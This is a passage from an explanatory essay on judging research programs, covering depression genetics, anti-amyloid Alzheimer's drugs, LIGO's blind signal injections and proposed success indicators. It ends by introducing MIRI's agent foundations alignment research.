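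Neither review stopped the research immediately. Hewitt (2011), a journal editor, wrote in *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies* that many findings of the previous decade were probably "wrong or misleading". Yet the review *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?* found 315 papers on genes and environments published between 2002 and early 2015, and about 67–83% of studies reported significant results. About 70% of the papers used samples that also appeared in other papers, so the evidence was less independent than the number of papers suggested. Researchers were still reviewing candidate-gene results in 2026, when *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* judged it statistically unlikely that any single variant would have a large, reliable effect on how exercise relates to depression.

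### Searching the whole genome

In genome-wide association studies, which replaced candidate gene studies, researchers test millions of variants instead of guessing which ones matter. They accept only results with a p-value below 0.00000005, which is 5% divided by a million. By the formula from earlier, even if only 5% of variants matter and the power is 9%, more than 99.99% of the positive findings are true, at least if the researchers have controlled for other sources of error. The disadvantage is that finding anything requires enormous samples.

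*Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) covers 688,808 people with depression and more than 4.3 million without it. The 697 associations lie in 635 regions of the genome. The largest earlier study, with about 371,000 cases, found 243. The researchers estimate that about 6% of common variants have some effect on depression, which is close to the 5% in the example above.

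A score that adds up a person's variants explains up to 5.8% of the variation in risk among people of European ancestry. Even if the 697 associations accounted for all of that, each would explain less than 0.01% on average, and a study would need around 100,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a typical one.

One of the 18 old candidates, the dopamine receptor gene DRD2, had the strongest association with depression of the 18,737 genes tested in 2025. About 8% of those genes were associated with depression, so a random list of 18 would contain one or two of them on average. It is more impressive that the list included the top gene, although another method for identifying the responsible gene in that region rated a neighboring gene equally likely.

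The newest results concern depression that begins early in life. *Scientists Studied DNA From 100,000 Depressed Teens* (Gray, 2026) describes a study of 106,684 people who became depressed in adolescence or early adulthood and 451,042 people without depression. The researchers found 66 variants in 19 regions and identified 56 genes, 38 of which showed signs of differing from the genetics of depression in general. This is another claim that genes matter differently in a particular group of people. It has much better evidence than the candidate-gene claims did, but other researchers still need to check the differences in new samples.

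Genome-wide studies have produced findings that replicate, but doctors cannot yet learn much from them about individual patients. Given one person with depression and one without, the 2025 score ranks the depressed person higher about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It works worst for people of African ancestry. The associations tend to involve genes that existing antidepressants act on, which suggests they could help in finding new drugs, but researchers still don't know how most of the variants contribute to depression.

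## Alzheimer's drugs that target amyloid

Alzheimer's disease is the most common cause of dementia. For more than thirty years, many of the largest efforts to slow it have targeted amyloid-beta, a protein fragment that collects in clumps called plaques in patients' brains. The early drugs failed. Two newer ones, lecanemab and donanemab, remove most of the plaque and slow patients' decline a little. This effect is probably real, unlike most of the depression-gene findings, but informed people still disagree about whether it shows that the program's basic understanding was right.

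### Why researchers suspected amyloid

John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out the amyloid cascade hypothesis in *Science* in 1992. They proposed that amyloid-beta builds up first and causes a second protein, tau, to form tangles inside nerve cells. The cells then die, and the patient loses memory and other abilities. If this is right, a drug that removes amyloid early enough should slow or prevent the later steps.

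The best evidence for the hypothesis is genetic. Cells make amyloid-beta by cutting it out of a larger protein called APP. The gene for APP is on chromosome 21. People with Down syndrome have an extra copy of that chromosome, and nearly all of them have plaques by middle age. In some families, a mutation in the APP gene, or in a gene for the enzyme that cuts APP, causes dementia, often before the age of 60. In 2012 researchers in Iceland found a rare variant that reduces amyloid production, and its carriers were less likely to develop Alzheimer's. This finding, made twenty years after the hypothesis was proposed, was the kind of new fact Lakatos asked for.

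But inherited mutations like these cause only about 1% of cases. They show that too much amyloid over a lifetime can start the disease, but removing amyloid from a 70-year-old who already has symptoms may not help. Many older people also have plaques without dementia, and symptoms correlate more closely with tau tangles than with plaques.

### Amyloid as a proxy

Alzheimer's usually progresses so slowly that researchers need more than a thousand patients and about 18 months to see whether a drug helps. In the 2000s they learned to use brain scans to measure amyloid plaque in living patients. They report the results in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with Alzheimer's. A small trial can show within months whether a drug lowers that number.

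A surrogate endpoint is a proxy that a trial measures in place of the outcome patients care about. For amyloid to be a valid surrogate, a drug's effect on amyloid has to predict its effect on the patient. Finding more amyloid in sicker people isn't enough to show this. Drugs called BACE inhibitors block an enzyme that cells need to make amyloid. Ackley, Wang and colleagues note in *Estimated Effects of Amyloid Reduction on Cognitive Change* (2023) that these drugs significantly harmed patients' thinking.

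### Drugs that missed their target

*Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer's disease* (Santos and Pereira da Silva, 2026) collects the scan results for seven antibodies, proteins designed to attach to amyloid. Three removed no measurable plaque. Bapineuzumab only stopped more plaque from building up in the patients scanned. Crenezumab made no significant difference. Solanezumab, which attaches to loose amyloid-beta instead of plaque, failed in a trial of 2,129 people with mild dementia.

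A critic could count these as failures of the hypothesis, but they hardly tested it, because the drugs had not removed the supposed cause. The other four antibodies did remove plaque:

| Antibody | People in trial | Amyloid removed, compared with placebo | Treated patients cleared of amyloid | Decline prevented, on an 18-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gantenerumab, trial 1 | 985 | 66 centiloids | 28% | 0.31, not significant |
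| Gantenerumab, trial 2 | 980 | 56 | 27% | 0.19, not significant |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE trial | 1,647 | 54 | 31% | Almost none |
| Aducanumab, EMERGE trial | 1,638 | 64 | 48% | 0.39 |
| Lecanemab | 1,795 | 59 | 67% | 0.45 |
| Donanemab | 1,736 | 86 | 76% | 0.70 |

The aducanumab results are for the high dose. "Cleared" means below a cut-off that varied somewhat between drugs. The gantenerumab trials lasted about 27 months instead of 18.

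### Aducanumab's approval

In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped both aducanumab trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, because an early look at the data suggested they would fail. Later that year, with more data, it announced that EMERGE had succeeded, although ENGAGE, which had the same design, had not. In November 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

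The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It used a faster procedure that accepts a surrogate endpoint, in this case amyloid on brain scans, if it is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. Three of its advisers resigned. Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, then paid for the drug only in clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

A surrogate is most useful when nobody has measured the real goal yet, but two large trials had already measured it, with conflicting results. *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*, a 2023 review, reports that patients in one of them, ENGAGE, lost about 60% of their amyloid with almost no benefit. The FDA therefore already had evidence that the surrogate could improve a lot without helping patients.

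### What a 27% slowing means

News reports usually said that lecanemab slowed decline by 27%. The scale behind this figure is the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). A clinician talks to the patient and to someone who knows them well, and rates six areas, such as memory and personal care, from 0 to 3. The total runs from 0 to 18, and higher is worse. In the main trial, which van Dyck, Swanson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease*, patients started at about 3.2. Over 18 months they worsened by 1.21 points on lecanemab and by 1.66 on placebo:

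$$\frac{1.66 - 1.21}{1.66} = \frac{0.45}{1.66} \approx 27\%$$

The smallest step in most of the six areas is half a point, so the average benefit was slightly less than one step in one area. If the placebo patients worsened at a steady rate, they had declined by 1.21 points after about 13 months. The lecanemab patients took 18 months to decline that much, so the drug delayed the decline by about 5 months.

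Both drugs' effects fall short of the smallest change on this scale that researchers estimate is meaningful, which is about 1 point for people with mild cognitive impairment, the stage before dementia, and 2 points for people with mild dementia. *Monoclonal antibodies against beta-amyloid protein (lecanemab and donanemab) should not be used*, a 2025 article, points out that donanemab also missed the threshold set in its trial's plan. That threshold was 5 or 9 points on a different, 144-point scale, depending on the stage of disease, but the drug and placebo groups differed by only 2.92 points.

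These thresholds are hard to apply to an 18-month trial. In the lecanemab trial, a drug that completely stopped the disease would have produced a difference of 1.66 points, which is below the 2-point threshold. To reach even 1 point, a drug would have had to slow the decline by 60%. People with mild dementia decline faster than that trial's average, so the 2-point threshold is not as far out of reach for them as these figures suggest.

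An average can also hide larger benefits for some people. In the donanemab trial, 23% of treated patients moved to a worse stage of the disease, compared with 34% on placebo. So the drug prevented or delayed, for about one patient in nine, a change that a family might well notice.

But patients need regular infusions and repeated brain scans. Donanemab caused brain swelling in 24% of patients, compared with 2% on placebo. Most of those with swelling had no symptoms, but the investigators attributed three deaths to the drug. The swelling also weakens the blinding, because patients and doctors who learn about it can guess who is getting the drug. Santos and Pereira da Silva think this could have distorted the results in either direction.

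### The exchange rate

Once a trial has measured both the proxy and the goal, anyone can calculate how much patients benefit for a given change in the proxy. Lecanemab removed 59.1 centiloids of amyloid and prevented 0.45 points of decline, or about 0.076 points for every 10 centiloids. Ackley and colleagues calculated this rate for lecanemab and a rate of 0.043 for gantenerumab.

They then worked out what four hypothetical observers with different starting beliefs should conclude from the new results. One observer expected amyloid removal to do harm, and another was optimistic because of earlier antibody trials. All four ended up expecting a small benefit, between 0.027 and 0.059 points per 10 centiloids, and could practically rule out a benefit above 0.1 points.

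The group posted this analysis in May 2023, before the full donanemab results came out. Donanemab removed 86 centiloids of amyloid, which at lecanemab's rate should have prevented 0.66 points of decline. The trial found 0.70. The match is closer than anyone should have expected, since the uncertainty in the rate allowed anything from about 0.3 to 1.0, and gantenerumab's rate would have given 0.37. Still, the result suggests that removing amyloid has a small, fairly consistent effect.

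The rate also limits what better drugs of this kind can achieve. Donanemab patients started with about 104 centiloids of amyloid and lost 87 of them. At the same rate, a new antibody that also removed the remaining 17 or so would prevent only another 0.13 points of decline over 18 months. With so little amyloid left to remove, any large gain would have to come from treating people earlier or for longer.

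Researchers can easily make a surrogate look better than it is. Scientists affiliated with donanemab's maker, Eli Lilly, divided patients into groups, averaged the results within each group, and looked for a link between amyloid and thinking across the groups. According to Brown University's *Alzheimer’s drug analysis may lead to misinterpretations of drug’s effects, study finds* (2026), this method hides how much individual patients differ and mixes treated patients with those on placebo, which loses the benefit of random assignment. In simulations, it made the link look 29 times as strong as it was. When the Brown team applied it to a failed solanezumab trial, the drug seemed to have worked.

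### The 2026 review and its critics

In April 2026 Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, pooled 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants in total. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* calls the effect on thinking and dementia severity "trivial". It adds that removing amyloid does not seem to bring meaningful benefits and that research should turn to other mechanisms.

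Many Alzheimer's researchers objected. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) noted that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that their makers had withdrawn. In *Letter to the editor*, written for the European Association of Nuclear Medicine, Van Weehaeghe, Varrone and colleagues (2026) argued that pooling weak drugs with strong ones had diluted the benefit and that 18 months was too short. The Cochrane team replied that it had also analyzed each antibody separately and that all seven fell below the thresholds for a meaningful effect.

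Both sides have interests that an outsider can check. Several of the letter's signatories have taken fees from companies that sell these drugs, and nuclear medicine specialists perform the amyloid scans. The Cochrane reviewers declared no such payments, but they now have an interest in defending their conclusion.

Santos and Pereira da Silva, who took no part in the review, offer the most convincing assessment. They accept Cochrane's average, which corresponds to about 0.29 points on the CDR-SB, but reject its conclusion about removing amyloid. Four of the seven antibodies removed only some of the plaque or none, so an average over all seven can't show what happens when a drug removes nearly all the plaque. They also agree with Cochrane that the benefits of lecanemab and donanemab are each below the usual thresholds.

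Regulators are divided too. The FDA has fully approved both drugs. The European Medicines Agency first refused both, then allowed them for patients who don't carry two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of swelling. In June 2025 the body that advises England's health service recommended against routine use of either drug, but it reopened its assessment in March 2026 after appeals.

Longer follow-up somewhat favors the drugs. When the donanemab trial ended, the placebo patients could start the drug. If the drug only relieved symptoms, these late starters should have caught up, but after three years the early starters were still 27% less likely to have moved to a worse stage. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that patients who took lecanemab for five years had a 36% lower risk of progressing than untreated patients in other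 studies. This is weaker evidence, because people who stay in a trial for five years may differ from the untreated patients in ways other than treatment.

### Was the theory rescued or corrected?

Supporters explained the early failures by saying that the drugs were too weak and that patients got them too late. Critics said that a sound theory shouldn't need so many explanations. An outsider can check whether each explanation led to a new test and how the test came out.

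The claim that the drugs were too weak did lead to a test, because anyone could check on a scan whether the next drug was stronger. Supporters also committed themselves in advance. In 2021, two years before donanemab's large trial ended, the review *Critical Appraisal of Amyloid Lowering Agents in AD* called it the most promising antibody. The review's evidence was a trial of 257 people in which donanemab slowed decline by 3.20 points on the 144-point scale, a result only just distinguishable from chance. *Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer Disease* reports a slowing of 3.25 points for similar patients in the large trial. Because the effect held up in a larger sample, unlike the depression-gene effects, the claim that the earlier drugs were too weak looks like a correction.

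Lecanemab, though, had missed the main goal of an earlier trial of 854 people. *A randomized, double-blind, phase 2b proof-of-concept clinical trial in early Alzheimer’s disease* reports a 64% probability of a sufficient benefit after a year, short of the 80% required. Gantenerumab removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab but failed. Supporters now say that patients benefit only when nearly all the plaque is gone, and the table roughly fits this. But the idea needs a new test, because it rests on a handful of trials with different patients and lengths, and its supporters already knew most of the results when they proposed it.

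The claim that patients got the drugs too late has not yet passed a test. In the A4 trial, people who had plaques but no symptoms received solanezumab or placebo for 240 weeks. *Change in Digital Cognitive Test Performance between Solanezumab and Placebo Groups* confirms that the drug did not help their thinking. Supporters can reasonably reply that solanezumab was too weak, since amyloid rose in both groups. But if they can blame either timing or strength, they can explain away the failure of a weak drug given early as well as a strong drug given late.

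Critics have a mixed record too. Those who said that removing amyloid would do nothing were wrong, but more cautious skeptics did better. *Effect of reductions in amyloid levels on cognitive change in randomized trials* (Ackley, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 14 trials and found that the data fitted either a small benefit or none, and that one convincing trial could settle which. Some critics have since moved from claiming "no effect" to claiming "no meaningful effect", just as supporters moved from hoping to stop the disease to celebrating slowing it by about a quarter.

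The tau results are awkward for supporters. If amyloid drives the tangles, removing it should slow their spread, but in the donanemab trial, scans of the front of the brain showed no difference in tau after 76 weeks. A blood marker of tau did fall, and *Amyloid immunotherapy for Alzheimer's disease*, a 2025 paper arguing for cautious use of the drugs, treats changes in such markers as signs that the drugs affect the disease itself.

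Critics also say the focus on amyloid left too little money for other ideas. Several researchers have told journalists that they lost grants or had papers rejected because they studied other causes. Nobody knows what those projects would have found. Companies did test several antibodies against tau, but these also failed.

A different kind of tau drug now looks more promising. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that diranersen, injected twice a year, slowed decline over 96 weeks by 38%, or 1.09 points on the CDR-SB. In points, that is more than twice lecanemab's effect, but it comes from a mid-sized trial in which higher doses worked less well at an earlier check. Even if a larger trial confirms the result, it won't settle the argument over amyloid, because the cascade hypothesis also gives tau a central role.

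The scandal over a 2006 paper matters less than many people think. Sylvain Lesné and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a cluster of amyloid-beta they called Aβ*56 impaired memory in rats. In 2022 *Science* published evidence that someone had manipulated images in the paper, and *Nature* retracted it in 2024. The paper had encouraged research on small, dissolved clusters of amyloid, and some laboratories probably wasted years looking for Aβ*56. But the amyloid hypothesis was already fourteen years old when the paper appeared, the genetic evidence didn't depend on it, and none of the antibodies in the large trials was designed to attack Aβ*56.

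The evidence so far supports the claim that amyloid contributes to the disease, but not the hope that removing it after symptoms begin will help patients much. Two trials are testing whether removing it earlier helps, by giving donanemab or lecanemab to people who have plaques but no symptoms. Neither had reported results by September 2026. If these drugs clear the plaques and people still decline as fast as on placebo, supporters will no longer be able to argue that the drug was too weak or given too late.

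## What separated success from stagnation

Protein researchers and the fusion scientists at NIF both reached their goals after long periods in which outsiders had good reason to doubt them. Machine translation researchers also succeeded, after abandoning hand-written rules. The candidate-gene studies of depression produced almost no lasting results, and people still argue about whether the amyloid drugs are a success. Because warning signs are easy to find in a program already known to have failed, a fairer test is to pick a date when the outcome was still open and ask what an outside judge could have seen then.

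The five cases suggest seven indicators:

1. Independent measure: people can tell whether the program has succeeded without accepting its theory.
2. Recorded predictions: members state what they expect before they know the result, and somebody keeps the record.
3. Shrinking gap: the difference between what the program's models predict and what new experiments find gets smaller.
4. Robust effects: an effect stays about the same size when the test gets larger or stricter.
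5. Tested proxy: somebody has measured how much the real goal improves when the proxy does.
6. Outside use: other groups rely on the results for work that would suffer if the results were wrong.
7. Exit condition: members have said in advance what result would make them give up the method.

The table applies them to each program, along with Lakatos's criterion and the Sarewitz–Nelson rules.

| | Translation, 1966 | Protein shapes, 2010 | Laser fusion, May 2012 | Depression genes, end of 2009 | Amyloid drugs, end of 2021 |
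|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measure | Yes, built by reviewers | Yes | Yes | Weak | Yes |
| Recorded predictions | Yes, but wrong | Yes, but poor for new shapes | Yes, but wrong | Few | Yes, but mostly wrong |
| Shrinking gap | No | No | No | No | Mixed |
| Robust effects | No | Yes, for proteins with known relatives | No | No | Mixed |
| Tested proxy | No | Hardly needed | Calculated only | No | Mixed |
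| Outside use | By-products only | Mainly the databases | Hard to judge | Wide but shallow | Scans more than drugs |
| Exit condition | None public | None public | A deadline | None public | For single drugs |
| Lakatos's criterion | Degenerating | Stalled | Degenerating | Degenerating | Mixed |
| Sarewitz–Nelson rules met | Two of three | All three | Two of three | None | None clearly |
| What happened | Another method worked decades later | Mostly solved in 2020 | Ignition in 2022 | Findings almost all false | Small benefit, still disputed |

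Adding up the rows would be a mistake. In May 2012 fusion had only slightly more in its favor than depression genetics had in 2009, yet NIF still achieved ignition ten years later. The clearest difference between the two is in the top row. NIF's scientists could not miss that they were failing, which gave them a reason to change the capsule. Candidate-gene researchers had little reason to change anything, because they kept getting results they could publish.

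The bad marks predicted the near future well, but they were much worse at predicting whether anyone would ever reach the goal. Four of the five programs came nowhere near success within the next five years, and the fifth produced drugs with a small benefit.

### Where each indicator helps and where it misleads

An independent measure makes failure visible. In a 1965 study that ALPAC cites, people who read physics texts in raw machine translation understood 29% less than people who read human translations. Even after editors had corrected the machine's output, readers understood 13% less. People can accept this result without knowing any theory of grammar. But the protein researchers had an excellent measure throughout their plateau, and funders could not tell from it when the plateau would end.

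Recorded predictions helped most in protein research, where CASP ended a period of exaggerated claims by testing predictions against hidden answers. In machine translation, recorded predictions could have misled a judge who checked only whether the program had made any. Dostert's forecast of useful translation in three to five years was public, dated and bold, which made the program look open to testing, but by 1959 the forecast had proved wrong. A judge should look at both the number and the share of predictions that came true, because a program that makes enough different predictions will get some right.

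In 2012, reviewers doubted that NIF would meet its deadline, mainly because its simulations didn't match its experiments, and they were right. But the gap between prediction and experiment would have misled someone judging protein research in 2010, because the main score had been flat for eight years. It helps to also track the intermediate quantity that is holding the rest back. The 2007 paper *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* lists finding the field's specific bottlenecks among the main goals of the CASP contest. Contact prediction was one of these bottlenecks, and it improved sharply in 2016, two years before AlphaFold. The gap between prediction and experiment has to be measured on new experiments, though, because anyone can shrink it on old ones by adjusting the model.

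The better amyloid drugs differ from depression genetics in that their effects held up in larger studies. The serotonin gene's effect disappeared in a sample of 14,250 people, while donanemab's stayed almost the same in a trial several times larger than the first. A strict judge might have wrongly dismissed NIF's record shot of August 2021 as luck, because the team at first failed to repeat it. When a repetition fails, it matters whether the explanation leads to a test. NIF's team blamed flaws in the capsules, made the capsules thicker and got ignition. Defenders of the serotonin gene finding blamed poor measurement of stress, and very large samples later gave them little support.

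The amyloid drugs show both how useful a tested proxy is and how long the testing can take. Once lecanemab's trial had measured the benefit per unit of amyloid removed, the same rate closely predicted donanemab's benefit. At the end of 2021, however, the best evidence was two aducanumab trials with conflicting results, and a judge who trusted only the negative one would have expected no benefit from lecanemab. At NIF, nobody could check whether a threshold factor of 1.0 meant ignition, because no target had ignited. Any program whose goal nobody has reached will lack a tested proxy, however well its members work.

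Outside use is evidence of progress only if the users have something to lose when the work is wrong. Otherwise it shows only popularity. Thousands of papers cited the 2003 serotonin study, but most of the researchers who cited it lost nothing if it was wrong. Groups in the 2020 protein contest took more of a risk. Lupas and colleagues found that, for one difficult protein, eleven groups had submitted a public server's prediction as their own best answer. The Chinese company Tencent ran the server, so the groups' scores depended on somebody else's method.

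Use of a by-product can mislead in another way. West German military translators tested computer-made glossaries in the 1960s, and those without one took 66% more time on average. The glossaries went into regular service in 1965. They were a real success, but they gave no reason to expect fully automatic translation. After eight years of work on fully automatic translation, Georgetown's researchers had still needed human editors to make the output usable, and the result was slower and more expensive than ordinary translation.

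The demand for an exit condition comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought a scientific theory's supporters must say what observation would make them give it up. Lakatos objected that some Newtonians would have been as baffled by this question as some Marxists. He was probably right about whole theories, but a funder can ask the same question about something smaller, such as a drug or a design, and the people who run drug trials routinely answer it. Their answers limit the losses on a bad drug, but they can also be wrong. Biogen stopped both aducanumab trials because of an early look at the data, and one of them later turned out positive. In protein research, a rule to stop after eight years without progress would have ended the work ten years before it succeeded.

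### Planting a fake discovery

Langmuir had the voltage switched secretly at Columbia to test whether researchers would report an effect that wasn't there. An outsider can also ask for a test of whether a team would recognize a real one. Physicists at LIGO, a pair of detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, tested themselves this way while looking for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space that Einstein's theory predicts and that nobody had yet detected directly.

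In 2009 LIGO's members and their partners at Virgo, a similar detector in Italy, agreed to let a few colleagues plant fake signals in the data. Two LIGO physicists describe the arrangement in Nautilus' *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*. About five people knew when and how to plant the signals. They used a magnetic field to move one of the detector's hanging weights as a passing gravitational wave would. Everyone else knew only that there might be a few fakes or none, so they had to treat every signal as possibly real.

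On September 16, 2010, the LIGO and Virgo teams detected a strong signal that looked like two very dense objects, such as black holes, spiraling into each other. It was a fake, planted as a blind test of their search. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *"Blind injection" stress-tests LIGO and Virgo's search for gravitational waves*, the teams calculated that noise would imitate the signal about once in 7,000 years. They searched for faults in the instruments, wrote a paper announcing the discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough. They learned that the signal was fake on March 14, 2011, when LIGO's director opened an envelope in front of about 300 colleagues and told them.

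The teams had passed the test. They had misjudged what kind of objects were merging and where they were in the sky, but within hours they traced both mistakes to bugs in the software that had produced the fake signal.

An earlier exercise had gone less smoothly. LIGO's public data archive lists a fake signal planted on September 22, 2007 (GWOSC, *S5 Burst Hardware Injections*). The sociologist Harry Collins watched the physicists discuss it and recounts in *Gravity's Ghost* (2011) that they took 18 months to agree on what to say about it. The 2010 signal took them six months. The two physicists in Nautilus think the main benefit was that the collaboration had finally agreed on how much evidence was enough before anyone had a real discovery to defend. When a real signal arrived in September 2015, the collaboration reused the checklist from the fake one.

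The exercise could not show that LIGO would ever detect a real wave. The physicists guessed in 2010 that their detectors weren't sensitive enough yet, and they rebuilt them before the 2015 discovery. A planted signal tests whether a team can find something, but the real thing may still be absent or out of reach. The physicists were also right to rule out noise based on the 7,000 figure, but that didn't tell them a colleague had planted the signal. Researchers who show that chance is an unlikely explanation still have to rule out the others.

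This check would have cost little in depression genetics. A funder could have hired a statistician to take the data from a typical study of 345 people and add an artificial gene variant that explained 0.1% of the variation in depression. The team would have missed it about nine times out of ten. The statistician could then have shuffled the diagnoses among the participants, so that any link between a gene and depression was due to chance, and counted how often the team still reported a finding. The check isn't possible at NIF, because nobody can fake an ignition well enough to test the people trying to produce one. Where it is possible, the person who knows what was faked should have no stake in the result. At LIGO, members of the collaboration filled this role and it worked, but an outsider has less reason to trust such an arrangement elsewhere.

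### How the older tests would have done

By Lakatos's criterion, NIF's fusion program in 2012 and depression genetics in 2009 would both have counted as degenerating, because new predictions had failed and researchers had adjusted their models afterwards. That judgment fits depression genetics well. It was also a fair description of NIF's record, but a poor guide to the program's next ten years. This would not have surprised Lakatos, who insisted that degenerating programs can recover.

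According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Urbach wrote a 1974 paper, with Lakatos's active collaboration, on why groups differ in their average IQ scores. He judged that the program explaining these differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence that people scored far higher than their parents' or grandparents' generation. Heredity could not explain that, because the generations were genetically the same, and the environmental program took the lead.

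At first sight, the Sarewitz–Nelson rules do better. Protein prediction met all three in 2010. A program that outputs the right shape works for anyone who runs it, CASP scored the results clearly, and researchers already had a method that worked for proteins with known relatives. Translation had no working method to build on and took decades. Fusion had none either, but judging by the dates in the table, it took only about as long as protein prediction. Depression genetics failed, and it met none of the rules, since a list of genes isn't a remedy.

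Even this partial success deserves some doubt. The rules were meant for social problems such as disease and illiteracy, so a goal like ignition is already a loose fit. The rule about cause and effect also assumes that the judge knows the cause. An antibody that removes amyloid embodies the solution to Alzheimer's only if amyloid drives the disease, which was the point in dispute. As a guide to speed, the rules were right about translation but wrong about fusion. They can mislead even when used for screening, as Almudi and colleagues recommend, because a funder who rejected every program without a working core would have rejected both translation and fusion.

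### How far two indicators should move an estimate

A judge who wants a number can start from a base rate and adjust it with Bayes's rule, which is simplest in odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. For each indicator,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{share of successful programs that show the indicator}}{\text{share of failed programs that show it}}$$

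The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the indicator is worthless, because it is equally common in both groups.

Suppose that 20% of comparable programs reach their goal within ten years, which gives odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that 60% of the successful programs and 30% of the failed ones have robust effects. Robust effects are then twice as common among successful programs, so a program that has them has odds of 0.5, or a probability of 33%. If 50% of the successful programs and 25% of the failed ones have outside users, then having outside users as well doubles the odds again to 1, or a probability of 50%.

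The last step is wrong if the two indicators tend to occur together, and they usually will, because people prefer to use results that hold up. Imagine 1,000 programs that fit these percentages:

| | 200 programs that succeed | 800 programs that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Robust effects | 120 | 240 |
| Outside use | 100 | 200 |
| Both | 84 | 144 |

Of the 228 programs with both indicators, 84 succeed, which is 37%. So outside use raises the estimate from 33% to 37%, not to 50%. The correct ratio for it compares only programs that already have robust effects. Among those, 84 of the 120 successful programs have outside users (70%), and so do 144 of the 240 failed ones (60%):

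$$0.25 \times \frac{0.60}{0.30} \times \frac{0.70}{0.60} \approx 0.58, \quad \text{which is a probability of about } 37\%$$

Goldman's novice faces the same problem when a second expert agrees with the first because both had the same teacher.

All these percentages are invented, since nobody has counted the indicators in a large sample of research programs. But a judge can avoid the worst double counting by grouping indicators that share a cause. For example, when a program's models improve, its predictions start to come true and the gap between model and experiment shrinks, so these two indicators should count as little more than one. Having an independent measure is a more separate indicator, because a program can have one while everything else is going badly.

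A missing indicator should lower the estimated chance of success. In the example, 640 programs lack robust effects and 80 of them succeed, or 12.5%. If nobody could have tested for the indicator yet, as with NIF's proxy, the estimate should not change.

### What five famous programs can't show

Ratios of 2 are modest, and five cases can't justify larger ones. In the most promising pattern in the table, the four programs with a good independent measure all led to something, and the one without it led to almost nothing. But even if half of all failing programs had such a measure, a single failing program would have a 50% chance of lacking it. The pattern is therefore very weak evidence, though the explanation for it is plausible.

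The five programs are also famous, and programs usually become famous by succeeding or by failing expensively. CASP has records going back to 1994 partly because the contest kept running. A program that faded after a few years, with no government committee to review it, leaves far fewer records. Many programs may have had a good measure, honest predictions and robust effects, and still stagnated.

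Hindsight affects the entries as well. Whoever fills in such a table knows the outcomes, and that knowledge can easily influence a vague entry like "mixed". The choice of date matters even more. If the date for proteins were 2016 instead of 2010, the gap would be shrinking, and fusion also looks better in 2018 than in 2012. One remedy is to have two people who don't know the history fill in the table separately, using only documents from before the chosen date. Finding such people would be hard for programs as well known as these, but easy for obscure ones.

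Whether a program succeeded also depends on whether it is defined by its method or its goal. The translation systems that ALPAC judged used hand-written rules, and the ones that eventually worked used statistics. Protein researchers in 2010 mostly weren't training the kind of large neural networks that later succeeded. Researchers did find genes that affect depression, but with a different method from the candidate-gene studies. Judged by their methods, several of these programs failed, though nearly all made some progress toward their goals. A judge should choose one definition before making a forecast, because otherwise almost any outcome can be called a success or a failure afterwards.

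### Deadlines, methods and goals

Many of the bad forecasts in these histories came from people who had good evidence for one claim and made a larger one. The easiest claim to support is that a program will miss a deadline, because a judge only has to compare what the program still needs with how fast it has been moving. NIF's outside reviewers were right about its deadlines three times.

Predicting that a method will fail takes some knowledge of how it works. In depression genetics, for example, the sample size calculation holds whichever gene the researchers pick and however good their reasons are. ALPAC had similar grounds for doubting translation by hand-written rules, because performance on selected sentences did not carry over to ordinary text.

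"This goal is unreachable" is a much bigger claim, because it also covers methods nobody has thought of yet. A law of physics can support such a claim, as conservation of energy does for perpetual motion machines, but no comparable law applied to any of the five programs. Bodner had found real instabilities in one way of imploding a capsule, but a capsule that shrinks less might still have worked. Pierce had noticed that listeners rely on their knowledge of the language, which didn't rule out a program that counts words.

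In 1966, ALPAC was more careful than its reputation suggests. The committee wrote that nobody could rule out machine translation arriving suddenly, though it thought this very unlikely.

A funder should respond differently to each claim. After a missed deadline, the funder can ask for a new date and a reason to believe it. If the method is failing, the money should go to other ways of reaching the same goal. Abandoning the subject is justified only if the goal is unreachable. Critics of the ALPAC report complain that funders largely abandoned machine translation because of evidence against one method.

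## MIRI's agent foundations research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is harder to judge than any of those five programs because it mostly produced theorems about machines that did not exist yet. According to MIRI's strategy update (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. Yudkowsky then concluded that a more intelligent machine would not automatically be more moral, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 its main project was agent foundations, which tried to build a mathematical theory of reliable reasoning and decision-making before advanced AI arrives. Agent foundations is an alignment agenda, meaning a line of alignment research with its own method and account of why that method should work.

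### Why start with theory

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) argued that testing alone could not show that a very intelligent system was safe, because the system might think of plans its designers had never imagined. The designers would also need to know exactly what problem the system was supposed to solve and why they should expect the system to solve it.

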